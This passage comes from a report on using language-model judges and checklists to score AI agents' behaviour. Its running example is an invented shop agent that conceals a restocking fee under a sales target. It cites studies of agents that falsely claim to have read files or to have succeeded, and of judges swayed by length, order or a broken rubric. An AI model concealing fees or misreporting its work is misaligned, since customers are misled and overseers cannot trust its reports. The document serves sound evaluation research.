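A tie counts as a failure, so these figures are not equivalent to coin-flipping. A judge that gave every run the same score would get 0%, as Qwen3-32B did on reasoning. Some failures therefore come from coarse scores, and do not necessarily mean that the judge preferred the flawed run. Ties still matter to an experimenter who wants to count flaws, because a judge that scores both runs the same has missed the flaw. The flaws were also planted, and the judges were models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

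Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's score on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. It was worse for flaws that emerge only over a whole run, such as drifting away from the question.

### Problems the judge could not solve

A judge that can't work out the right answer has nothing to compare the agent's answer with, and may accept it because it looks right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) saw something similar while running judges on real contracts and code. The judges over-rewarded tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and gave too little weight to defects that a reader finds only by working out what the code does when it runs.

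But checking is often far easier than solving. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if finding them would have taken years. The argument applies where checking takes about as much skill as solving, as it can with unfamiliar code. Better judges will help there, but experimenters usually want to test the newest agents, which are improving too. The argument hardly matters for the shop, since a judge needs no special ability to see whether a message mentions a $12 fee.

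### Length, order and family resemblance

A judge's verdict can also depend on features unrelated to the outcome. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight judges choose between pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. Their measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless filler was 0.547 for the small judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges were less biased, but none was unbiased.

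Answer order can bias a judge only when it compares two answers, and the experimenter can then ask twice with the order reversed. The shop's judge reads one conversation at a time, so this bias doesn't arise. Length and fluency are a bigger worry, because the sales target may change both.

Comparing a judge with human labels may not expose this problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. These reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This doesn't prove that layout swayed the voters, since good answers may also be better laid out. But it does mean that a judge could agree with people fairly often while relying on the wrong features.

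Chen and colleagues propose testing whether the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the measured property alone, and whether it changes when a minimal edit changes that property. In the kettle conversation, deleting the agent's praise of the kettle should leave the verdict at "concealed", and adding "a $12 restocking fee applies" before the click should reverse it.

Judges may also favour text from their own model, a bias known as self-preference. It is hard to measure from the judge's scores alone, because the judge's model may have written the better answer, and only an independent reference label can distinguish the two explanations. The bias is most dangerous when the conditions use different models and one is related to the judge's model. Both of the shop's conditions use the same agent, so any self-preference would affect both, though perhaps not equally.

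### Replacing the judge, or asking it again

Companies retire and update their models, so a long project may have to change judges partway through. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of 14,882 judge calls, distinguishes several possible effects of a change. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the experimenter can correct for that. If it ranks the same outputs in a different order, no overall rescaling will recover the old scores, and the experimenter has to score everything again. If it can't tell the outputs apart, it is unsuitable as a judge. Scoring a fixed set of old outputs with the new judge shows which of these has happened.

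Even the software that runs a judge can affect its verdicts. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same prompt on a newer version of that software. The flag rate on faults that leave the reply unchanged ranged from 20% to 26%, compared with 34% to 76% on the older version.

A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The nine human raters agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967. Both models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate current judges are.

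A majority vote doesn't help much either when a judge repeats the same mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Experimenters can mostly avoid problems from changes in the judge by keeping one version of it and scoring both conditions in a single batch, in mixed order. If the judge changes later, the results will be harder to compare with those of other studies, but this won't affect the measured difference between the conditions. Scoring programs that rely on live websites need the same care.

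### The same rule in every condition

A program applies one written rule to the neutral and the sales-target conversations, and anyone can read the rule and run it again. The judge's prompt is also the same in both conditions, but the standard the judge applies isn't written down and may shift with the agent's tone.

The same rule can still favour one condition over another. Answer-matching programs, for example, undercounted some models' successes far more than others'. In Mohammadi's study, the original rule checker missed all 50 faults in which the script looked up the order a second time when it should have read the policy. Mohammadi then tried a rule that required the tools to appear in a set sequence. It caught all 50 faults and raised no false alarms on the correct scripted runs. But the rule was fitted to the order the script used, and it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that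 the original rules had passed. If the agent followed that sequence in one condition and varied it in the other, the rule would score the two differently even if customers got equally good service.

Wahi reports a stranger failure in software that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software adopted the broken instructions.

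A fixed rule doesn't guarantee equal error rates across conditions. Its advantage is that the experimenter can trace a mistake to a particular line, fix that line and rescore every run in every condition. Correcting a judge's prompt is less predictable, because the new wording may also change verdicts that were right before.

### What a judge can do that a program can't

Many outcomes have no factual check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of research agents cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, while research is much broader. In its two case studies, the researchers who did the original work graded the agents' results. An experimenter who accepted only factual checks could not measure such work. Even Wahi, who wants mechanical checks to be able to overrule a judge, calls judges the only scalable option for questions of meaning.

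Mohammadi's rule checker has the same limit. It caught every skipped eligibility check but none of the 50 replies with an invented promise, because it doesn't read replies. The judge that checked each step wasn't much better. It flagged one of the four different invented promises every time, but the other three in only one of 42 cases.

A narrow check can also miss the point of the question. One of Flynt's Perspective questions was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. The contract's answer was no, because staff in Patty's role can't open meeting transcripts. That answer is correct if "could have known" means "had permission to open the record", but this definition is debatable because people also learn things by attending meetings.

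Much of the evidence against judges comes from judges that lacked the relevant facts, and supplying those facts can make them more accurate. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge given the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% of answers to questions with one correct answer, and on at least 99% for two other types of question. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave older judges the harder task of grading 330 answers about company reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the correct answers, but it matched the human grades in only 68.7% of cases, or 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" were counted as the same grade. A reference answer probably helps most when the judge only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing.

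The judge must also stick to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether an answer is correct according to the supplied reference, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge is doing a different task. But a judge that sticks to the reference will repeat any errors in it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges gave low scores to correct answers that the reference had left out. Averaging several judges' scores can't remove such errors when all the judges share them.

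The facts given to the judge can also be a record of what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents claim to have read files that they never opened. A program lists the files whose contents reached the agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 compares that list with the agent's report. The program determines what the agent read, so the judge only has to interpret the agent's claims. *MCAIR* (2026) similarly splits false reports of success into whether the agent completed the task and whether it reported doing so.

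*Trilemma* also covers what the agent knew. One judge reads the agent's messages and tool results and flags false claims. A second reads the agent's written reasoning up to the flagged message and looks for a passage where the agent acknowledges that the claim is false or unverifiable. It has to quote the passage and give its timestamp. A judge like this can still misread the evidence, but its task is much narrower than deciding whether the agent was honest.

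### Choosing a scorer for each outcome

The experimenter can start by asking what would settle the outcome without relying on the agent's own account. If a reliable record would settle it, a program should score it. If the record settles only part of it, the program should score that part and pass the facts to a judge, which interprets the remaining words. If there is no such record, a judge or a person has to decide from written criteria, and the experimenter needs human labels to check the judge. If the scorer can't see where the behaviour would show, the experimenter has to record more or stop measuring that outcome.

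It also helps to know whether the scoring program tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) scores answers to search questions by exact match and uses a judge only for the answers that fail. This can correct a program that is too strict, but not one that accepts wrong answers.

A program should score outcome A, an order changed without consent, because the order log shows whether the customer clicked to confirm. A judge that reads only the conversation might wrongly accept an agent's "as you confirmed" when the customer never clicked. The program may also flag changes where the customer typed "yes, go ahead" but never pressed the button. If the shop accepts typed consent, a person can review the flagged changes in both conditions and clear those cases.

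For outcome B, a concealed fee, the program should select only the exchanges that carried a fee and give the judge the amount and the messages sent before the click. In the kettle conversation, the judge would only have to decide whether any of those messages disclosed the $12 fee. It would still have to read the sales patter, which might influence its answer.

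## How does a checklist constrain a judge?

An open question such as "Was the agent honest?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as dishonest, how much each lapse matters, and how bad the conversation must be to warrant a "no". With a checklist, the experimenter makes these decisions before scoring starts, and the judge only decides how each check applies to the conversation.

### Turning an outcome into checks

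The experimenter first defines the outcome so that the judge can't substitute a broader one. For outcome B, a concealed fee, the agent must disclose both the fee and its amount before the customer clicks. The experimenter also rules that "standard terms apply", the awkward case from the kettle conversation, does not disclose a fee.

Splitting the definition into yes-or-no checks stops the judge from choosing its own criteria. Each check should describe something a reader can point to. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, allows "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism" but not "Discusses the mechanism well". *PRBench* (2025), which uses criteria written by finance and legal experts, limits each criterion to one aspect of the answer. "Did the agent mention the fee and its amount?" breaks that rule, and judges may disagree when the agent mentions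 the fee but not its amount.

It is less clear whether the judge should see the checks one at a time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, sends each check in a separate request so that the answer to one doesn't affect the others. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no noticeable difference in a pilot, so it asks related questions together to save money.

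Some checks don't fit every conversation. If the customer never asked about the price, the judge can't assess whether the agent answered that question truthfully. The judge therefore needs two more options: "not applicable" when the situation a check covers never arose, and "cannot tell" when the text is missing or unclear. With these options, the judge doesn't have to guess, but it does have to decide when to use them, so the experimenter has to write down when each is allowed and how it affects the score. For checks the judge can't assess, Autorubric's settings include leaving the check out, giving it partial credit and counting it as failed.

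In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of the language models' abstentions came from one set of chatbot conversations, and nearly all of those were on whether the chatbot recovered from its errors. One judge abstained on 17 conversations that people had labelled "Yes" (14) or "Somewhat" (3). Perhaps the chatbot had made no error, and the judge treated this as "not applicable" while people treated it as success. Human readers and the judge need the same instructions for such cases, or differences in how they fill in the form will look like disagreements about the conversation.

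The judge should also quote a passage to support each answer. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a method for grading essays and summaries in which a program checks the cited evidence against the text. This stops the judge from relying on a passage that doesn't exist, although a real passage may still fail to support the answer. Quotations are also less useful for checking a "no" than a "yes", because a judge that finds no disclosure has nothing to quote. For outcome B, "no" is the answer that matters most, and verifying it means reading all the messages.

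The checklist's wording must be final before the judge scores any output that counts. RULERS stores the finished checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A language model writes the checklist and might write a different one next time, so scoring stays consistent only if the same version is reused. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper by the developers of a research assistant, also froze the judge model, its settings and the order of scoring before comparing their product with others.

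Freezing a checklist's wording constrains the experimenter as well as the judge. An experimenter who rewrites a check after seeing the scores may favour the wording that produces the larger difference between conditions, even without meaning to. The experimenter should therefore draft the checks using trial conversations from both conditions and leave those conversations out of the results.

Finally, code combines the answers, so the judge does not control the weights or the threshold. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show what can happen when a model combines the answers itself. They told six open-weight models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. Under their rule, a response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the model had to call the result undetermined.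 The rule explicitly forbade majority voting.

The models handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them followed the majority of criteria, which the rule forbade. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so a current judge can probably apply a written rule. Code still costs less to run, but it can't run until someone has written the rule. When the rubric didn't mention trade-offs, even GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, picked winners without stating the assumption it needed in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

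### One conversation, scored both ways

In this invented conversation, a customer wants to exchange a two-slice toaster for a four-slice one. The agent writes, "The four-slice model is $15 more, and a small restocking fee applies to this exchange." The customer asks whether the new toaster takes bagels. The agent says it does, adds that the customer's mornings are about to get a lot better, and sends the confirmation button. The customer clicks it and is charged $24, which includes a $9 restocking fee.

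The judge gets the amount of the fee and the messages sent before the click, and fills in this list:

| Check | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent say that a fee applies to this exchange? | Yes | "a small restocking fee applies to this exchange" |
| 2. Did the agent state the amount of the fee? | No | No passage found |
| 3. If the customer asked about fees or the total cost, did the reply include the fee? | Not applicable | The customer asked only about bagels |
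| 4. If the agent quoted a total, did it include the fee? | Not applicable | "$15 more" is a price difference |
| 5. Did the agent avoid saying that there was no fee or that the shop would waive it? | Yes | No such statement found |

The agent counts as having concealed the fee if any applicable answer is "no". If no answer is "no" but at least one is "cannot tell", a person reads the conversation. The answer to check 2 is "no", so the label is "concealed".

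An open judge might instead write, "Yes, the agent was honest. It answered the customer's question, and it mentioned the restocking fee before the customer confirmed." That is a reasonable reading, and the experimenter would record no concealment. If another open judge answered "no", the experimenter couldn't easily tell whether the two judges had read the messages differently or held the agent to different standards. With the checklist, anyone who thinks that mentioning the fee is enough can drop check 2 and recompute the labels without running the judge again.

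The judge can still misread "$15 more" as a total and answer "no" to check 4. This wouldn't change the label here, but the same mistake would produce a false positive in a conversation where the agent had stated the $9 fee separately.

### Combining the answers

The same five answers can produce different labels under different rules:

| Rule | How it works | Result for the toaster conversation |
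|---|---|---|
| All must pass | One applicable "no" is enough for "concealed" | Concealed |
| Count | The share of applicable checks passed must reach a threshold | 2 of 3, or 67%: disclosed if the threshold is 50% |
| Weighted points | Each check carries points, and the share earned must reach a threshold | 5 of 8, or 62.5%, if the checks carry 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 points: disclosed if the threshold is 50% |
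| Critical checks | A "no" on a critical check decides the label, and another rule combines the rest | Concealed if check 2 is critical |

With a threshold of 70%, the count and the weighted points would both give "concealed". If the code treated "not applicable" as a pass, the count would rise to 4 of 5, or 80%, and the label would be "disclosed" again. These choices can affect the label as much as the judge's reading does.

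The all-must-pass rule suits an outcome with several necessary parts, such as a proper disclosure, but a single wrong answer can change the label. Partial credit suits general quality, where no single feature is decisive. Among medical benchmarks, PhysicianBench requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a case, while HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

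The original HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses weighted points. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward content that a good response should have, and negative points penalise errors and dangerous advice. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula:

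score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

Suppose a conversation has positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a negative one worth −8 for making an error. A response that meets the first two but also makes the error gets (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%. A model's overall score is the average over conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

Checklists can be long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request, for a total of 41,180 requests.

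A heavy penalty can still leave an invalid response with a high score. PRBench calls criteria worth −8 to −10 "critically detrimental" and describes them as errors that make a response fundamentally invalid. But under a formula like HealthBench's, a response that earned all 40 available positive points and made one −10 error would score 75%. If an error makes a response worthless, the rule should set the score to zero or cap it. K-Dense BYOK does something similar by marking requirements as central or supporting and giving its top score only to work that meets every central one.

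Each question in OpenBioRQ has five to eight checks, worth 1 to 3 points each. The checks cover facts that the answer must mention, uncertainties it must acknowledge, claims it must back with real evidence, and things it must avoid, such as inventing a citation. The judge marks each check as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The score is the average of these marks, weighted by points, and an agent "solves" a question if it scores at least 0.5.

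One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its seven checks are worth 18 points. An answer that only acknowledges the two listed uncertainties (6 points) and avoids the two forbidden claims (5 points) scores 11/18, or 0.61. That is above the 0.5 threshold, so the question counts as "solved" even though the answer names no treatment or mechanism and cites no evidence. This may be intended, because Jeong wants to reward honesty about open questions, but "solved" suggests a fuller answer. Jeong calls the threshold a reporting convention and points out that the average scores put the three strongest agents in the same order.

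Weights are also hard to choose well. CheckEval uses an unweighted score, the share of questions answered "yes". Lee and colleagues tried learning weights from human-rated summaries instead, but this helped only a couple of their 12 judge models and made most of the others slightly worse.

### Who writes the checks

CheckEval divides the work of writing the checklist between people and a model. People first choose the qualities to measure, such as the fluency of a summary, and split each into narrower parts, such as grammar and formatting. Lee and colleagues kept this stage for people because models tended to confuse qualities such as coherence and fluency. People also write a few seed questions, such as whether every word is spelled correctly.

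GPT-4o then adds questions from new angles, such as whether every sentence is complete, and more detailed versions of the seed questions, such as whether names are spelled correctly. Next, GPT-4o filters the list, keeping a question only if "yes" means better quality, the question fits the quality being measured, and it doesn't repeat another question. For fluency, 4 seed questions grew to 39, and filtering left 35.

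Human reviewers would have removed another one or two questions per quality, mostly because they overlapped with others. Removing them barely changed the results, presumably because one duplicate among 30 questions has little effect on the count. A duplicate would matter much more on a list of five checks.

HealthBench's criteria came from physicians, while a language model drafts OpenBioRQ's. In both cases, a checklist that is frozen keeps any mistakes in it. Hisada and colleagues saw this when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. In one case, replacing a cough syrup's name with a Japanese product's would have made the checklist penalise a correct statement about the ingredients, because the two products have different ingredients.

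The researchers compared machine-translated criteria with versions that physicians had reviewed. Where the wording differed, the grader's verdict changed in 17.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% when it regraded the same text. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so most of these changes would not show in the ranking. GPT-5.5 wrote most of the adapted text, and the physicians rewrote only 4.4% of criteria from scratch. Having a model draft criteria for experts to review therefore looks practical, although experts who start from a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

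### What the judge still decides

A detailed checklist can still contain vague terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". People from different political traditions interpret these phrases differently, and the judge has to choose an interpretation in borderline cases.

Experts face the same problem. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians applying fixed criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Disagreement was more likely when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but not when the medicine itself was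 uncertain. Missing information explains only a small part of the disagreement, but an experimenter can address that part, for example by telling the shop's judge the amount of the fee.

Judge models also differ in how strictly they apply the same checks. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 fixed criteria to reports by AI research agents. OpenAI's agent scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges ranked the three agents in the same order and agreed on 78.5% of the individual answers. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis and 14–15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth. These differences are another reason for the shop to use the same judge in both conditions.

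### Why agreement between judges is useful but not enough

Checklists can make judges agree more often. Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, on news summaries and chatbot replies. They compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a method that asks the judge to rate each quality on a numerical scale. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which correct for chance as Cohen's kappa does but work for groups of raters:

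| Texts and judges | Alpha, G-Eval | Alpha, CheckEval | Kappa, G-Eval | Kappa, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 12 judges | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, small judges | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot replies, all 12 judges | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot replies, small judges | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The gain in agreement depends heavily on the statistic. For chatbot replies, it is 0.39 by alpha but only 0.11 by kappa. If we compare just the three best judges for each method, kappa on those replies barely rises, from 0.56 to 0.57. The evidence is stronger for summaries, where the gain across the 12 judges is large by both statistics. Having only two possible answers doesn't explain the whole gain, because CheckEval stayed well ahead on summaries when the researchers reduced G-Eval's ratings to two values. All these judges are now old models,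 and the small ones agreed poorly even with a checklist.

Jeong reports a larger improvement. When judges rated answers on a few broad qualities, the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.35, where 1 means that two judges ranked the answers in the same order. With the frozen checklists, the correlation rose to 0.82. Jeong credits the freezing, but the checklists also had more specific criteria and gave judges simpler options to choose from, so the comparison can't separate these effects. Nobody has yet compared the checklist scores with those of human experts.

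Agreement between judges has practical benefits. If two judges give the same conversation opposite labels under the same definition, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement reveals a problem before anyone collects human labels. Scores that depend less on the choice of judge are also easier for other researchers to reproduce. When a judge's answers vary at random, the experimenter needs more conversations to detect the same difference.

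Judges that agree can still share a mistake, and a badly written checklist can cause one. Without check 2, all the judges could answer the remaining checks on the toaster conversation correctly, and the code would wrongly label the fee as disclosed.

In a separate part of Jeong's study, which didn't use the checklists, two models judged whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them. The models agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.755, but on a sample of 50 citations their agreement with a human reader was only 0.29 for one model and 0.51 for the other. The reader was not a medical expert, and Jeong had chosen the sample to include many difficult cases, so the models may have been right more often than the reader. Their agreement with each other doesn't show whether they were, and Jeong plans to have medical experts label the citations.

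## Does a checklist make a judge more accurate, or only more consistent?

Judges that apply the same checklist tend to agree with one another more often, as the CheckEval results showed. Testing whether they are also right more often requires comparing their answers with reference labels. Several studies have done this, and their results range from a clear improvement in accuracy to the rejection of nearly every correct output. Most of the difference between these results comes from what the checks require.

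### Comparisons with human labels

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judges increasingly detailed instructions for rating text. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt only asked about quality, 0.468 when it named a criterion such as coherence, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described each score. With the full description, Llama 3 8B's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium's fell from 0.367 to 0.334. These are old models, and judges may not need a definition of coherence, but they do need definitions for outcomes they can't guess, such as whether "standard terms apply" counts as disclosing a fee.

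*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested checklists directly. GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods. Eight judge models used them to choose between two answers (885 pairs) and to rate single answers from 1 to 5 (250 answers). Each judge also evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then compared never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only where the ten verdicts varied enough.

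When judges chose between two answers, using a checklist selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. When judges rated single answers, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference. Those ratings were a poor target because the human experts did not agree closely with each other. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

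Furuhashi and colleagues also tested how removing individual checks affected the scores of one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In the checklists that had moved its scores away from the human ones, about 40% of the checks contributed to the shift, though usually only slightly. When the researchers read a sample of these checks, they considered more than 85% usable. A sensible check can therefore make a judge agree less with people, perhaps because the judge misapplies it or because the people gave it little weight.

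*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer much stronger support for yes-or-no checks. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, and nine experts graded 303 reports by AI research agents. Three judge models graded the same reports, and the researchers measured their agreement with the experts by macro F1, which averages F1 scores across the possible grades. For each grade, F1 combines how often the experts agreed when the judge gave that grade with how often the judge agreed when the experts gave it. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

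But the researchers got the two-grade results by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". If a human chose "partially" and the judge chose "not", they disagreed on the three-grade scale and agreed on the two-grade one, though neither had reassessed the report. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer grades, about 0.33 with three equally common grades and 0.50 with two. The gap is a reason to avoid a middle grade that the experiment doesn't need, but it doesn't show that yes-or-no questions make a judge read more accurately.

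The wording of the criteria had a clearer effect. Adding short examples to them raised two-grade agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points, for example from 0.760 to 0.564 on reports by Google's agent. The human experts had presumably graded against the original criteria, so the judge may have been applying a different standard.

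### More consensus, but no closer to the experts

When judges disagree about a check, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such checks improves them, using five judge models from three companies. They split existing rating guidelines into separate clauses and identified those the judges disagreed about most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses after reading the disputed examples and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of the other clauses.

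On SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by three experts, agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.577 to 0.646 (a gain of 0.069, 95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was 0.572 when the model rewrote the control clauses instead, so the gain depended on which clauses it rewrote.

The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably improve. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order. Tau changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so there could have been a small gain or loss. On two other collections, of medical conversations and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical test was unlikely to show much, because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of its cases.

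Disagreement between judges can reveal that a check is unclear, but not which reading the human raters had in mind. Suppose the shop's judges are split over whether "standard terms apply" discloses a fee, and the human raters thought it didn't. A model could rewrite the check to say that it does, and every judge would then agree on the wrong label. The experimenter should therefore decide what an unclear check means before a model rewords it.

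Judges can also reason correctly about a check and then record the wrong answer. One medical criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a response consisting only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. The fifth check in the toaster conversation, "Did the agent avoid saying that there was no fee or that the shop would waive it?", could lead to the same mistake. It would be safer to ask whether the agent said either of these things and have the code treat "yes" as a failure.

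### The same reports with different checklists

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept the judge and the outputs fixed and changed the checklist. They invented cloud systems for 12 companies, each with an inventory of facts that included two security problems. An agent's report on a system had to mention both. The researchers prepared 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw: a missing problem, an invented one, a problem in the wrong place or an exaggerated danger. The judge saw the inventory, the report and the checks, and a report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every check.

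Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one when it used six checks per system written by a researcher. It again caught every flawed report when it used 12 checks per system written by Claude Opus 5.5, but it passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. It passed 2.1% of the correct reports when it used only the first eight of those checks, and 100% when it gave an open verdict instead of using a checklist.

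Opus's checks failed correct reports mostly because the checks required things the task did not. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and nobody was logging access to it. A correct report described both problems. Opus's checklist also required the report to recommend closing the folder and to mention some minor missing safeguards.

Changing the judge made little difference. With three Claude models as judges, the hand-written checks passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports, and Opus's checks passed between 0% and 4.2%. Asgari and colleagues conclude that the checklist sets the standard and the judge mostly applies it. That conclusion may be too strong, since all the judges came from one company and most of the checks concerned plain facts in an inventory. In the earlier Autorubric test, judges from two companies scored the same agent 15 points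 apart on the same criteria, many of which left more room for interpretation.

The open verdict had the opposite weakness, because the judges passed most reports that left out a problem. Sonnet passed all of them, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. All three judges also passed every correct report. The prompt asked whether each report was correct and didn't mention completeness. In this test, a good checklist was far more accurate than an open verdict, but a bad checklist was useless.

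### Checks for what is missing

A checklist catches omissions only if it starts from what should be there. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, showed this with questions whose reference answers had several parts. Half of the 400 candidate answers were complete, and the other half covered only the first half of the reference. Judges had to recognise which were incomplete:

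| What the judge did | GPT-4.1, correct labels | Claude Opus 4.6, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the answer's claims and looked for each in the reference | 56.5% | 77.8% |
| Judged the answer as a whole, using a short list of criteria | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer | 93.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it checked the answer's claims, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. It recognised 87% when it went through the reference's claims instead. On other questions, where the wrong answers stated common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims worked about as well as judging the whole answer, or slightly better.

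These results depend on a strict standard of completeness. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, checking the reference's claims was the least accurate of the three methods, though only by a few answers.

A concealed fee is an omission too, so the shop's checks should test whether the messages mention the fee, instead of whether each statement is true.

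### General checks on texts that people had labelled

Asgari and colleagues repeated their test on two collections with human labels. They took 160 texts from RAGTruth that language models had written from given sources, either to answer questions or to summarise news. Human annotators had found unsupported claims in half of them. They also took 146 summaries of conversations from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the conversation. Opus wrote ten general checks for each collection, in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten.

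| Scoring | RAGTruth: faithful texts passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful texts caught | Average | SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 84% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85% | 86.3% | 77.4% | 82% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 76% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68% | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80% |

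Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, gives equal weight to good and bad outputs. By that measure, no checklist clearly beat the open verdict on either collection, and all ten checks did much worse on RAGTruth. They caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful texts but rejected about half of the faithful ones that the open verdict had passed.

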